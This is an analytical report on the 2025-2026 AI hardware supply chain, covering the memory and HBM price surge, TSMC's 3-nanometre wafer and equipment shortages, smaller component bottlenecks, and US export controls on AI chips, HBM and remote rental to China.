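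Some DRAM prices rose by more than 600 per cent during 2025, and flash storage by over 300 per cent, according to CNAS. The increases continued in 2026. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that the contract price of a common 2-gigabyte DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. A laptop with 16 gigabytes needs eight of these chips, so the cost of its memory rose from $70 to $384.

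Consumers bought fewer devices as a result. In May 2026 CNAS cited forecasts that the PC market would shrink by 11 per cent that year and the smartphone market by 13. By the third quarter, shipments of both were down about 20 per cent. Samsung made a record operating profit of 107.4 trillion won (roughly $80 billion) in that quarter, while its phone business lost money. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, reports that Apple raised its prices and took on $33 billion of new purchase obligations to secure supplies. Even Meta decided to keep some older data centres running longer because it couldn't get new servers fast enough.

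HBM's use of wafers was only one cause of the memory shortage. AI agents also increased demand for ordinary DRAM, because they browse websites and run other programs, and much of that work happens on ordinary servers. Even a perfect model of HBM would therefore have missed part of the shortage. Counterpoint Research, as quoted by TechRadar, found that HBM revenue nearly doubled in the third quarter of 2026, but its share of DRAM revenue fell because revenue from other kinds of DRAM grew even faster.

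The price rise also changed how much memory makers earn from a wafer. If HBM needs three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, it has to sell for three times the price to bring in the same revenue. The HBM in Nvidia's B200 cost about $15 a gigabyte, while ordinary DRAM had sold for around $2, so a wafer earned much more when used for HBM. By October 2026 DRAM cost about $16 a gigabyte and HBM4 was heading towards $32, only twice as much, so on those figures a wafer of ordinary DRAM earned more. Long contracts stop the makers from switching quickly, but HBM buyers will probably have to pay more to keep their share of the wafers.

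### Forecasts and outcomes

Analysts had expected memory sales to recover from the slump, and at first their forecasts were only moderately too low. Bajarin describes a forecast from late 2023 of $130 billion for 2024; actual sales were $165 billion. A few months into 2024, the industry body World Semiconductor Trade Statistics predicted that memory sales would grow 76.8 per cent that year (WSTS (2024)), close to the actual 79.3. A longer-range model from 2024 predicted combined DRAM and flash sales of $206 billion in 2025. WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026) puts 2025 memory sales at $230 billion.

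In the same model, sales then stayed almost flat, at $214 billion in both 2026 and 2027. Other forecasts were also far too low, even those made much later. WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Approaches USD 1 Trillion in 2026* (2025) was published only a month before 2026 began. By April, Gartner (2026) was forecasting more than twice as much as WSTS had. The newest full-year estimate, in EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026), includes actual results for the first three quarters.

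| Forecast made | By | Memory sales in 2026 ($ billion) | December 2026 estimate ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Model described by Bajarin | 214 | 4.8 |
| December 2025 | WSTS | 295 | 3.5 |
| April 2026 | Gartner | 633 | 1.6 |
| June 2026 | WSTS | 804 | 1.3 |
| July 2026 | Bajarin | 550 to 570 (estimate) | 1.8 |
| December 2026 | WSTS, in EconoTimes | 1,023 (estimate) | 1.0 |

Bajarin's July estimate is already out of date. According to Counterpoint Research, DRAM alone brought in $97 billion in the first quarter and nearly $200 billion in the third. If revenue in the second quarter at least matched the first, and the fourth at least matches the third, DRAM revenue for the year will be more than $590 billion, excluding flash.

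Nearly all the error is in prices, because DRAM shipments have barely grown. Buyers of AI servers won't give up a whole server to save on memory, so a moderate shortage can raise the price enormously. A simple model of demand shows how:

*new price ÷ old price = (quantity wanted at the old price ÷ quantity available)^(1 ÷ elasticity)*

Elasticity here is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. Suppose it is 0.2. If buyers want 10 per cent more than the industry can make, the price rises by a factor of 1.6. If they want 35 per cent more, it rises by a factor of 4.5. An analyst who is off by a fifth on the quantity buyers want could therefore be off by almost a factor of three on revenue. Revenue also grows much more than the amount of memory buyers get.

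Suppliers underestimated the market too. By December 2025 Micron expected the HBM market to reach about $100 billion in 2028, two years earlier than it had previously forecast, according to Futurum Group's *Micron Technology Q1 FY 2026 Sets Records; Strong Q2 Outlook*.

Forecasts for 2027 may be no better. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) predicts that the big cloud companies' capital spending will rise 98 per cent in 2026 and another 50 per cent in 2027, with memory's share rising from 47 to 68 per cent. These figures imply that spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment, would fall by about 9 per cent in 2027. That would be odd during a construction boom, so either memory's predicted share is too high or the predicted total is too low.

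### New factories and new suppliers

A new memory factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion and usually takes several years to start producing, according to CSIS. SK Hynix is building plants in South Korea and the United States, but they are unlikely to relieve the shortage before late 2027 (CSIS, *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*). In June 2025 Micron added a second factory in Boise, Idaho, to its American plans, which now total $200 billion over more than 20 years. It said in its *Fiscal Q3 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* that it would also package HBM in the United States, but only once it made enough DRAM wafers there. Micron has since bought an existing factory site from the Taiwanese chipmaker PSMC for $1.8 billion, which should be quicker than building from scratch.

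Memory makers' spending on machines is growing much more slowly than their sales. In June, the industry association SEMI (2026) expected them to spend $52 billion on equipment for 300-millimetre wafers in 2026, up 29 per cent, and $57 billion in 2027. Based on sales estimates, this spending would fall from almost 18 per cent of revenue in 2025 to about 5 per cent in 2026. The memory makers therefore have the money to expand faster, but they need cleanrooms and machines, and they fear building too much.

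DRAM makers also gain less from better technology than they used to. Ma and Patterson note that the capacity of a DRAM die once quadrupled every three to six years. The next fourfold increase, counting from the 8-gigabit dies of 2014, will take more than ten years. The industry must therefore get more of its growth from making more wafers, which requires more factories.

Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and even the EUV machines to go in them, according to Epoch AI. This would shift the risk of a glut from SK Hynix to the customers, which could persuade the company to build more, but it wouldn't speed up cleanroom construction. If the machines are scarce as well, one customer's funding may only move that customer ahead of others in the queue.

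In November 2026 The Information reported that TSMC was drawing up plans to make 3D DRAM at Nvidia's request. 3D DRAM has several layers of memory cells within one die, whereas HBM is a stack of finished dies. TSMC didn't deny the report, but said that it doesn't comment on rumours and that its mission is to make logic chips for its customers. It has some experience with memory, which it sold until 2008. Parekh points out that volume production could still take years and that all three big memory makers are developing the same technology. If TSMC succeeded, AI companies would have a fourth major supplier of memory, but they would depend even more on TSMC.

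China's CXMT is further along. It already sells ordinary DRAM and now ranks fourth in HBM, according to Parekh. Every phone or PC that uses CXMT's ordinary DRAM frees some of the other companies' wafers for AI, even if no American AI chip ever uses Chinese HBM.

### Shortage until 2030 or a glut

The heads of the memory companies expect a long shortage. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, has said it could last until 2030, and the chairman of its parent group, Chey Tae-won, expects supply to fall more than 20 per cent short of demand through that year. Parekh reports that SK Hynix has sold its output through 2029 and Samsung through 2027. Physical constraints support their forecast for the next year or two, since few big factories will open before 2028 and each generation of HBM needs more wafers per gigabyte. But sellers benefit when customers fear a shortage, because those customers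 sign longer contracts at higher prices.

Companies that buy memory chips also expect the shortage to get worse. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese company that builds memory modules, thinks the worst will last through mid-2027 and that supply won't catch up before late 2028. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who said supply from the leading makers would shrink by 30 to 50 per cent for two to three quarters. This probably refers to what is left for smaller buyers after the cloud companies have taken their share, rather than to total output, because the makers aren't closing factories.

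The consultancy Sigmaintell is more optimistic about supply. *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall* (Chiang, 2026) reports that Sigmaintell expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 as capacity grows, with a possible downturn in 2029. In April, Gartner expected significant price relief in late 2027. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) describes a risk of overcapacity, which is how past memory shortages ended. Several companies opened factories at about the same time, after demand had slowed. By the same price formula, with an elasticity of 0.2, a supply 10 per cent larger than demand would cut the price by 38 per cent.

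A shortage until 2028 could be followed by a glut in 2029, because high prices fund extra factories. A shortage through most of 2027 is the safer prediction, since it depends on construction that has already started late. Predictions for 2030 depend on how much memory AI companies will want by then and on the terms of supply contracts. After the pandemic, chip customers cancelled duplicate orders, and manufacturers bore the losses. SK Hynix has sold output through 2029, but this protects it against a glut only if its customers have to pay for memory they no longer need.

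## Wafers, chipmaking machines and small parts in 2026

Until the end of 2025, AI companies could get processor dies more easily than the memory or packaging that went with them. That changed when the big chip designers moved to the same TSMC process, 3 nanometre. By December 2026 TSMC had no spare wafers, and it blamed its machine suppliers.

### Why wafers were a soft limit

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 12 per cent of the leading-edge wafers made for 2025 chips. To find the total, it divided TSMC's revenue from its 5- and 3-nanometre processes by estimated wafer prices, then added the roughly 10 per cent that other companies make. The result was 3.2 million to 3.5 million wafers, of which the four designers used about 400,000.

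AI chip companies could have doubled their wafer supply if other buyers had given up only 14 per cent of theirs. They could also afford to outbid those buyers. The logic dies in Nvidia's B200 cost less than $1,000, so paying twice as much for wafers would have added at most 3 per cent to the cost of a chip that sells for about $32,000. Phone makers have much less room in their prices to absorb higher wafer costs.

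Outbidding works only while other buyers still have wafers to lose:

*largest possible growth from outbidding = 1 ÷ AI's present share*

| Wafers | AI's share | Growth if every other buyer left |
|---|---|---|
| All 3- to 5-nanometre, 2025 | 12% | 8.3 times |
| TSMC 3-nanometre, 2026 | Just under 60% | 1.7 times |
| TSMC 3-nanometre, 2027 | 86% | 1.2 times |

Chiam and colleagues' estimates for 2026 and 2027 cover more kinds of chip, which explains part of the jump from 12 per cent. But the supply available to AI designers had also shrunk. A die designed for a 3-nanometre process can't be made on a 5-nanometre line without a redesign, which can take a year or more. Once designers had moved to 3 nanometres, they couldn't use spare 5-nanometre wafers for their new chips.

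### The move to 3 nanometres

TSMC began selling 3-nanometre chips in 2023, mostly for phones and PCs. Chiam and colleagues write that the first version had poor yields and cost too much for the improvement it offered. TSMC then introduced a cheaper version that needed far fewer EUV steps, and more customers adopted it.

AI designers usually arrive after phone makers because their dies are so large. A simple model of random defects shows why this matters:

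*share of dies without a defect = e^(−defects per square centimetre × die area)*

With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 90 per cent of phone processors measuring one square centimetre have no defects, compared with 45 per cent of AI dies measuring eight square centimetres. AI chip designers can save many of the faulty dies by switching off the damaged parts, but they still have a good reason to let phone makers use a new manufacturing process first while TSMC reduces the defects.

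Several AI chip designers moved to the 3-nanometre process at about the same time. Google's TPU v7 was already in production on it in 2025, and Amazon's Trainium3 followed in early 2026. In 2026 Nvidia also started replacing its Blackwell chips, which use a version of the 5-nanometre process, with Rubin. Rubin systems also need 3-nanometre host processors, network switches and chips for their optical links. Nvidia had announced Rubin in June 2024, so forecasters had more than a year to consider what would happen when it joined the other chips on the process.

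Chiam and colleagues also estimated that phones would use 437,000 3-nanometre wafers in 2026. If phones took all of the 40 per cent not going to AI, TSMC's 3-nanometre total would be about 1.1 million wafers. The total is probably somewhat higher, because PC processors also take some of that 40 per cent, but it is still well below the 3.2 million to 3.5 million wafers that Epoch AI counted across all leading-edge processes.

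Factory utilisation gave little warning. CNAS reports that TSMC's 3-nanometre lines were running at about 70 per cent of capacity in early 2025. By the end of the year they were near or above 100 per cent. Utilisation can exceed 100 per cent because TSMC's rated capacity allows time for maintenance, some of which it was postponing. Chiam and colleagues report that TSMC also began sending some steps to other factories to free up its 3-nanometre lines.

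Phones were the most likely source of extra wafers, since their shipments had fallen by about 20 per cent by the third quarter of 2026, partly because memory was expensive. If phone makers had given up the same share of their 3-nanometre wafers, that would have been enough for about 560,000 more Rubin GPUs, based on Chiam and colleagues' figures. The true number is probably lower, because shipments fell most for cheap phones, which don't use 3-nanometre chips. The wafers that phone makers gave up weren't enough to end the shortage.

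### How TSMC divides its wafers

When DRAM ran short, its price rose several times over. TSMC's C.C. Wei instead promised to keep prices stable (Morales, 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time’*). Customers therefore had to compete for an allocation, and anyone judging the shortage by wafer prices would have underestimated it.

This also limits how far AI companies can outbid others. Chiam and colleagues say that TSMC gave AI customers clear priority over consumer electronics in 2026. But CNAS reports that TSMC also reserved capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even when they paid less. TSMC wants to keep those customers in case AI demand collapses. 何 reports that in December Wei asked what would happen to his other customers if he gave all his capacity to one.

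Customers had few alternatives to TSMC. Samsung and Intel are its main competitors in chips this advanced, and both are behind it. A newer Japanese company, Rapidus, doesn't plan to start mass production until 2027. Samsung has won orders for two generations of Tesla's AI chips, although Tesla is also using TSMC for them. A designer that switches manufacturers has to adapt its chip to a different process, so Samsung and Intel are more useful for chips planned several years ahead than for easing a shortage in 2026.

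### The shortage of chipmaking machines

TSMC first spoke publicly of a shortage of wafers, then of a shortage of the machines that make them. In November 2025, according to CNAS, Wei said that demand for advanced chips was about three times what TSMC could supply. Customers who expect to receive only part of an order tend to ask for more than they need, so the true gap was probably smaller. In April 2026 Wei told investors that supply wouldn't meet demand until 2027.

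In June Wei told reporters that advanced chipmaking equipment was also in short supply. Wang reports that equipment makers blamed their suppliers for not delivering enough components. Wei still expected supply and demand to balance eventually, because companies in the supply chain wouldn't want "to suffer the pain for a third consecutive year".

TSMC's own planning contributed to the problem. At a trade show in September, its senior vice-president Cliff Hou described how far the company had raised its plans for buying machines. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026) reports that TSMC first estimated its 2026 machine purchases at the end of 2025, then raised the estimate to about 1.5 times the original in the first quarter and 1.9 times in July. A supplier that had prepared to deliver 20 per cent more than the first estimate could have met only 63 per cent of the July one.

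Machine orders change this sharply because they depend on how much capacity a chipmaker wants to add:

*machines to buy = machines needed next year − machines in place + replacements*

Suppose a chipmaker has 100 production lines and plans to add 10, then decides it needs 119 lines instead of 110. Its target has risen by 8 per cent, but the number of new lines it has to equip has risen by 90 per cent. The effect also works in reverse, so machine makers risk a collapse in orders whenever chipmakers stop growing. Machine makers had little reason to expand before the boom reached them. TSMC's capital spending didn't exceed its earlier peak until 2025, and ASML's sales of EUV machines fell from 53 in 2023 to 44 in 2024.

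At the groundbreaking of TSMC's fifth factory in Arizona on 4 December, Wei told customers that he had no more wafers for them and that he had invited the equipment makers because "they did not give us enough tools" (Edser, *'They did not give us enough tools'*, 2026). He then named executives from ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research, and joked that customers should remember their faces and go to them instead (三立新聞網, *沒多餘晶圓了！魏哲家點名3大設備商高層「台積電晶圓不夠去找他們要」*, 2026).

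Wei had an interest in blaming somebody else, and in March Chiam and colleagues had attributed the main delay to TSMC's cleanrooms. Both explanations could be right, since a company needs machines only once it has somewhere to put them. Wei had also made the same complaint six months earlier in a more serious setting, and TSMC's rising purchase plans make the complaint plausible.

His choice of companies suggests that the shortage goes beyond lithography. Applied Materials and Lam make machines that deposit thin layers on a wafer and etch them away. A production line needs all of these machines, so a missing etching tool can leave an EUV scanner underused. ASML has no competitor in EUV, while Applied Materials and Lam compete with each other and with Tokyo Electron of Japan. Still, a chipmaker has to test a replacement machine carefully before using it in production.

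The machines missing in December will mostly affect chip supply in 2027. Engineers need months to install and adjust a new machine, and an advanced wafer then spends about three months in the factory.

### Server processors

AI servers need CPUs to prepare data, manage the GPUs and run the programs that AI agents use. Intel and AMD make most of them, while Nvidia, Amazon and Google design their own. CNAS judged in May that CPU shortages were likely as agents did more web browsing and similar work.

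Intel told investors in October 2025 that it couldn't make enough processors for servers and PCs, and supply problems held down its revenue forecast again in January 2026. This is strong evidence that Intel lost sales, but weaker evidence that a lack of CPUs left AI chips idle, because many Intel processors go into ordinary computers and some AI servers use other companies' CPUs.

Part of the CPU shortage comes from the wafer shortage. Nvidia's Vera processor, which accompanies Rubin, uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process, so Nvidia has to divide its wafer allocation between the two chips. Intel makes many of its server processors in its own factories, so those don't compete with Rubin for TSMC's wafers. But Intel was short of capacity on its older processes, in which it had little reason to invest.

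### Optical components and circuit boards

Copper wires can carry very fast signals only a few metres, so large AI clusters use optical fibre for longer links. A transceiver at each end turns electrical signals into light and back. Companies such as Lumentum, Coherent, Broadcom and Mitsubishi Electric make the lasers inside transceivers, and China's InnoLight and Eoptolink are among the largest makers of finished transceivers. Demand for these links rises with the number of chips and the speed of each connection.

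Printed circuit boards connect the chips within a server. AI servers need boards that have many more layers than a PC's and use materials that weaken fast signals less. Victory Giant in China, Unimicron in Taiwan and TTM in the United States are among the many manufacturers, so no single company could cut off the supply. But a general board factory can't quickly switch to making the most demanding designs.

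The evidence is fairly good for both parts because Broadcom, which buys them and also makes optical components, listed them among its supply limits in December. Lumentum had told investors in late 2025 that it couldn't meet demand for its lasers. These statements suggest that shortages delayed some products as well as making them more expensive. They don't show how many AI chips were held up by a lack of transceivers or boards. Broadcom also listed TSMC's wafers as a limit.

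### Substrates and glass cloth

The substrate is the small board under a packaged chip. Ibiden and Shinko in Japan and Unimicron in Taiwan are among the main makers of substrates for AI chips. The substrate's wiring sits between layers of an insulating film that comes almost entirely from the Japanese food company Ajinomoto. In 2021, Intel and AMD both said that a substrate shortage was holding back processor sales. As AI packages grow, each one uses more substrate, and larger substrates are harder to make without defects.

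A substrate's core contains woven glass fibre, which keeps the substrate from bending when it heats up. Bending can break the solder joints, so large packages need glass cloth that expands very little. Nitto Boseki, a Japanese company, makes most of the world's supply of this cloth. Other companies make glass cloth, but chip companies have to test a new supplier's material thoroughly because a fault may appear only after months of heating and cooling.

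In 2025 Mitsubishi Gas Chemical, which uses the cloth to make substrate materials, warned customers of delays. Nitto Boseki raised prices by 20 per cent that August and planned a new production line for about 2027. This is good evidence that the cloth was scarce and substrate makers had to wait for it. But the materials the warning covered go mainly into phone and memory chips, so it doesn't show that AI processors went unfinished. Substrate makers could also supply AI customers first and leave makers of cheaper chips to wait.

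### Test capacity and helium

Chipmakers test dies before packaging them and test the complete package afterwards. Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States sell most of the machines that test advanced processors, and contractors such as ASE and King Yuan in Taiwan do much of the testing. Bigger chips take longer to test, so a company may need more machines even if it ships the same number of chips.

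Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* that shortages at TSMC were pushing demand towards outside assembly and testing companies. This is only indirect evidence of a shortage in testing, because extra demand can fill a test contractor's order book without delaying its customers. The article gives little evidence of whether finished packages were waiting to be tested.

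Chipmakers blow helium behind the wafer during etching to carry away heat, because it conducts heat well and doesn't react with anything. The United States and Qatar produce most of the world's helium, as a by-product of natural gas. Qatar produces about a third and usually exports it through the Strait of Hormuz. South Korea, where SK Hynix and Samsung make most HBM, buys much of its helium from Qatar.

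Past interruptions to helium supply mainly raised costs. In 2022, after accidents and shutdowns at plants in Russia and the United States, suppliers rationed deliveries and prices rose steeply, but chip factories kept running. They can recycle some of their helium and pay more for it than most other users can. A long loss of Qatari supply would be harder to manage, because liquid helium slowly boils away and companies can't keep large stocks for long. In June 2026, Wei listed testing, cooling and electricity among the AI industry's needs but not helium, which suggests that TSMC had more pressing shortages.

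### Orders after the fall in share prices

AI stocks fell in autumn 2026 as investors worried that demand would slow. In early December the main index of American chip stocks dropped another 6.4 per cent, 何 reports. Yet at the Arizona ceremony that week, the heads of AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm publicly asked TSMC for more capacity. AMD's Lisa Su said she couldn't leave the stage without asking for more wafers, according to 凤凰网.

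TSMC's sales also held up. Its October revenue was NT$587 billion, or about $18 billion, almost 60 per cent more than a year earlier. But customers had ordered those wafers months before, so the revenue doesn't show how they reacted to the fall in share prices. According to *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心* (DIGITIMES, 2026), Hou said in late November that short-term swings wouldn't change the industry's growth. He was speaking at a meeting that Taiwan's premier had called to support confidence in the economy, so his optimism is weak evidence.

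Orders could fall some way before anyone outside TSMC noticed. If customers want 30 per cent more wafers than TSMC can make and then cut their requests by a fifth, they still want 4 per cent more than its capacity. TSMC's factories stay full and its revenue doesn't change, even though unmet demand has almost disappeared. Earlier signs would be changes in the purchase commitments that Nvidia and other designers publish in their accounts, or a cut in TSMC's orders for chipmaking machines.

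New factories won't help much before late 2027. TSMC's second Arizona factory should begin volume production of 3-nanometre chips in the second half of that year, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), while the fifth has no public production date. CNAS reports that customers had booked TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity through 2028, and that they booked all of its fourth Arizona factory's capacity before construction began. TSMC has raised its planned investment in Arizona from $165 billion to $265 billion, but the extra spending won't increase wafer output until the buildings are ready and the machines arrive.

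## Export controls, 2018 to 2026

The Dutch and American governments have tried to slow China's AI programme by restricting EUV machines, then fast AI chips, then high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and, since November 2026, the renting of chips abroad. Each time, officials had to decide which part mattered most, and Chinese companies turned to whatever the rule didn't cover.

### EUV machines and Huawei's chips, 2018 to 2020

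In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship an EUV machine to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. American officials wanted to stop the sale but had no authority over it, because American parts made up less than 25 per cent of the machine's value. They lobbied the Dutch instead. The licence expired in mid-2019, before ASML had delivered the machine, and the Netherlands didn't renew it.

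SMIC could still buy immersion scanners. In 2022 TechInsights examined a SMIC chip and found that the company had reached 7 nanometres without EUV, by printing the finest layers in several exposures. The Dutch decision had raised the cost of making advanced chips in China but had not prevented it.

Chinese companies could also order chips from Taiwan. TSMC made Huawei's Ascend AI chips until 2020, when the United States claimed authority over chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American tools. The rule worked only if TSMC knew who its customer was. In 2025 CSIS reported, citing government sources, that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend dies that reached Huawei through other companies. That year the United States told chip factories to presume that an advanced die from an unapproved designer was an AI chip.

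### October 2022: arithmetic and links between chips

In October 2022 the United States restricted AI chips for every buyer in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Commerce Department's export-control office, required a licence for any chip that met both of these conditions:

- Its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits per operation, was at least 4,800.
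- Its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes a second in total.

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 4,992, and its links carry exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The Bureau would normally refuse a licence for it. The link condition made sense for training, because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly during a large run.

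The controls covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to change only one specification. It soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the A100's arithmetic speed but slower links, at 400 gigabytes a second. It then offered the H800, a similar version of the H100. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers wrote software that worked around the slower links.

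The rule expressly left connections to "volatile memories" out of the link calculation. HBM is a volatile memory (it loses its contents without power), so a chip's memory bandwidth did not count toward the threshold.

The same rule restricted equipment for Chinese factories that made processors at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, DRAM at 18 nanometres and below, or flash memory with 128 or more layers. Japan and the Netherlands added their own controls in 2023, and the Dutch rules covered the newer immersion scanners. Chinese chipmakers bought the equipment they still could, and China's share of ASML's revenue rose from about 14 per cent in 2022 to 36 per cent in 2024.

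### October 2023: more arithmetic, no links

A year later the Bureau dropped the link condition, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) kept the arithmetic score, now called total processing performance (TPP), and added a second measure:

*performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres*

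The density limit prevents a designer from escaping the rule by selling smaller chips. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. If Nvidia cut it into four chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the old limit of 4,800. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be about 19.

The new rule had two tiers for data-centre chips.

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for sales to China |
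|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Notice to the Bureau, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Notice to the Bureau, which has 25 days to object |

The Bureau had also received reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. It extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever their data centres were, and to dozens of other countries, where it would usually approve sales to local buyers. It did not restrict renting computing power from data centres, but asked cloud companies for comments on the subject.

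### How the H20 passed

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under these limits. Analysts estimate that it sold about a million of them in China in 2024. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed, but more memory and faster access to it.

| | H100 | H20 | October 2023 limit that the H20 had to stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations a second | 989 trillion | 148 trillion | Counted through TPP |
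| TPP | About 15,800 | About 2,370 | 2,400 |
| Performance density | About 19 | About 2.9 | 3.2 |
| HBM | 80 GB | 96 GB | None |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB a second | 4.0 TB a second | None |
| Links to other chips | 900 GB a second | 900 GB a second | None |

The H20 generates text faster than the H100 because it has more memory bandwidth, which is usually what limits generation speed. For a single user running a model with 70 billion one-byte weights, the H20 generates 57 tokens a second and the H100 at most 48.

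The H20's advantage grows when it serves several users at once. At 2.5 gigabytes per conversation, it can hold ten conversations in memory alongside the model, compared with four on the H100. To generate one token for each conversation, the H20 then reads 95 gigabytes, which takes 24 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes less than 10 milliseconds. It generates about 420 tokens a second in total, compared with 170 for the H100.

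The H100 is faster than the H20 at work limited by arithmetic. Reading a 10,000-token prompt with this model takes about 1.4 quadrillion operations, which take 1.4 seconds on an H100 and 9.5 on an H20. Training would take more than six times as long on H20s as on the same number of H100s. The H100 also generates text faster when an operator spreads a model over many chips. It overtakes the H20 once more than about 22 users share each fetch of the weights, ignoring the memory for conversations.

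The rule allowed the H20 because the Bureau, by its own account, had revised the thresholds to catch chips useful for training advanced AI. By that standard the rule worked well, since the H20 trains models slowly. But reasoning models, which generate much more text, arrived in late 2024 and made the H20 more valuable. Developers train these models partly by having them write and grade large numbers of answers, so the H20's fast memory also helps with some of the training.

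### HBM before and after December 2024

Until the end of 2024, Chinese chip designers could also buy HBM separately and attach it to their own processors. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and others had been stockpiling Samsung's HBM since early that year in case Washington restricted it, and that China accounted for around 30 per cent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year.

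The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) almost 26 months after the first chip rule. The control covers memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of the stack's area. Every type of HBM then in production exceeded that limit, and a stack of HBM3, an earlier generation, delivers about 7. The Bureau justified the control by citing the memory capacity and bandwidth that advanced AI models need.

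The rule took effect on 2 December, but exporters did not have to comply with the HBM provisions until 31 December. Epoch AI values the 7 million stacks that Samsung shipped to China that month at about $1.4 billion, or $200 each. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so the shipments were enough for up to 875,000 chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks. If both estimates are right and most of December's shipments went to Huawei, it got about half of its stockpile in the last month before exporters had to comply.

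In its 2023 rule, the Bureau had rejected a request for longer delays before new controls took effect, because a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers. The later 29-day delay still gave buyers enough time to stockpile memory.

Memory in a finished processor package was also exempt, so every H20 sold to China still legally included 96 gigabytes of HBM. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that some traders were exploiting the exemption by attaching HBM to cheap processor dies with weak solder, which let Chinese buyers remove the memory and reuse it.

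### From banning the H20 to selling the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. Officials now recognised that memory bandwidth could make a finished chip worth restricting, but they imposed the requirement by letter and published no general threshold. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 stock and orders that it could no longer sell to China.

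The US ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chips to China lasted about three months. In July 2025 the government said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to hand over 15 per cent of its H20 revenue from China. By then Chinese regulators were discouraging purchases. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is better than the H20 at training models and generating text. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the terms in January. The Bureau now considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800. Nvidia's B200, at about 36,000 and 8,000,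 exceeds both limits.

The rule sets a published limit on memory bandwidth, which the earlier chip rules lacked, but it allows chips far more powerful than the H20. An exporter can send China at most half as many units of a product as it has shipped to US customers. An independent US laboratory must test samples, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

The exporter must also certify that the sale won't delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from similar or more advanced chips for American users. This was an attempt to address the chip shortage as well as China. But TSMC divides its capacity among many customers, so it is hard to tell which chips it would have made instead. Each H200 also uses HBM, which was scarce in 2026. The condition on American orders protects the memory supply only indirectly, and only for orders of the exporter's own chips.

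### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

A Chinese company that couldn't import an H100 could legally rent one in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The 2023 licence requirement applied if the Chinese company or its subsidiary was buying the chips, but not if a Malaysian company bought them and rented them out.

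In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for AI chips worldwide, with different terms for different tiers of countries. The Trump administration announced that May that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Some exporters apparently thought older requirements were no longer enforced either. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded them that they still needed licences to supply Chinese-owned companies abroad, as they had since November 2023 (Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* gives the history). The guidance did not order legitimate operators of existing data centres to stop work.

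The Bureau finally restricted renting on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. This threshold equals about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also applies if the operator starts serving Chinese customers on this scale after buying the chips. Operators that already did so have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

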